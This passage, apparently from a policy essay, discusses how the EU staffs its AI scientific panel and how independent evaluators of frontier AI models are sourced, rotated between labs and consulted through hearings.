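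The EU has filled its panel despite the scarcity of experts. The Commission recruited 60 independent experts, the most its regulation allows, by 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The UN had more than 2,600 candidates for its 40 places. But the EU panel covers everything from fundamental rights to measuring computing power, and at least four-fifths of its members must come from the EU or a few neighbouring countries, so even a full panel may not include enough people who can test the most advanced models.

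Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models are expected to bring in qualified, independent outside evaluators for their riskiest models, unless they have searched and found none. The exception is realistic because evaluators may be in short supply, but it gives companies a reason not to search very hard. A public list of approved evaluators would make a company's claim to have found none easier to check.

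Term limits have a different drawback. US law requires the lead partner on a listed company's audit to hand over after five years, but the firm can stay and keep its knowledge of the client. Embedded evaluators may need to move sooner if Beim's interviewee was right about how quickly attitudes change. But an evaluator who moves to Anthropic after a year inside OpenAI takes a lot of secret knowledge with her, and both companies would have good reason to object. A period outside the labs between postings would help, as long as someone pays her salary during it.

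Excluded experts can still inform the EU panel's work, because the panel can hold hearings with outsiders. The Commission must publish who took part and what the panel concluded. A lab's director could use a hearing to explain how a safety test works, or why a proposed threshold would miss the most dangerous models. The members would hear most of what she knows without giving her a vote on what to do about it.
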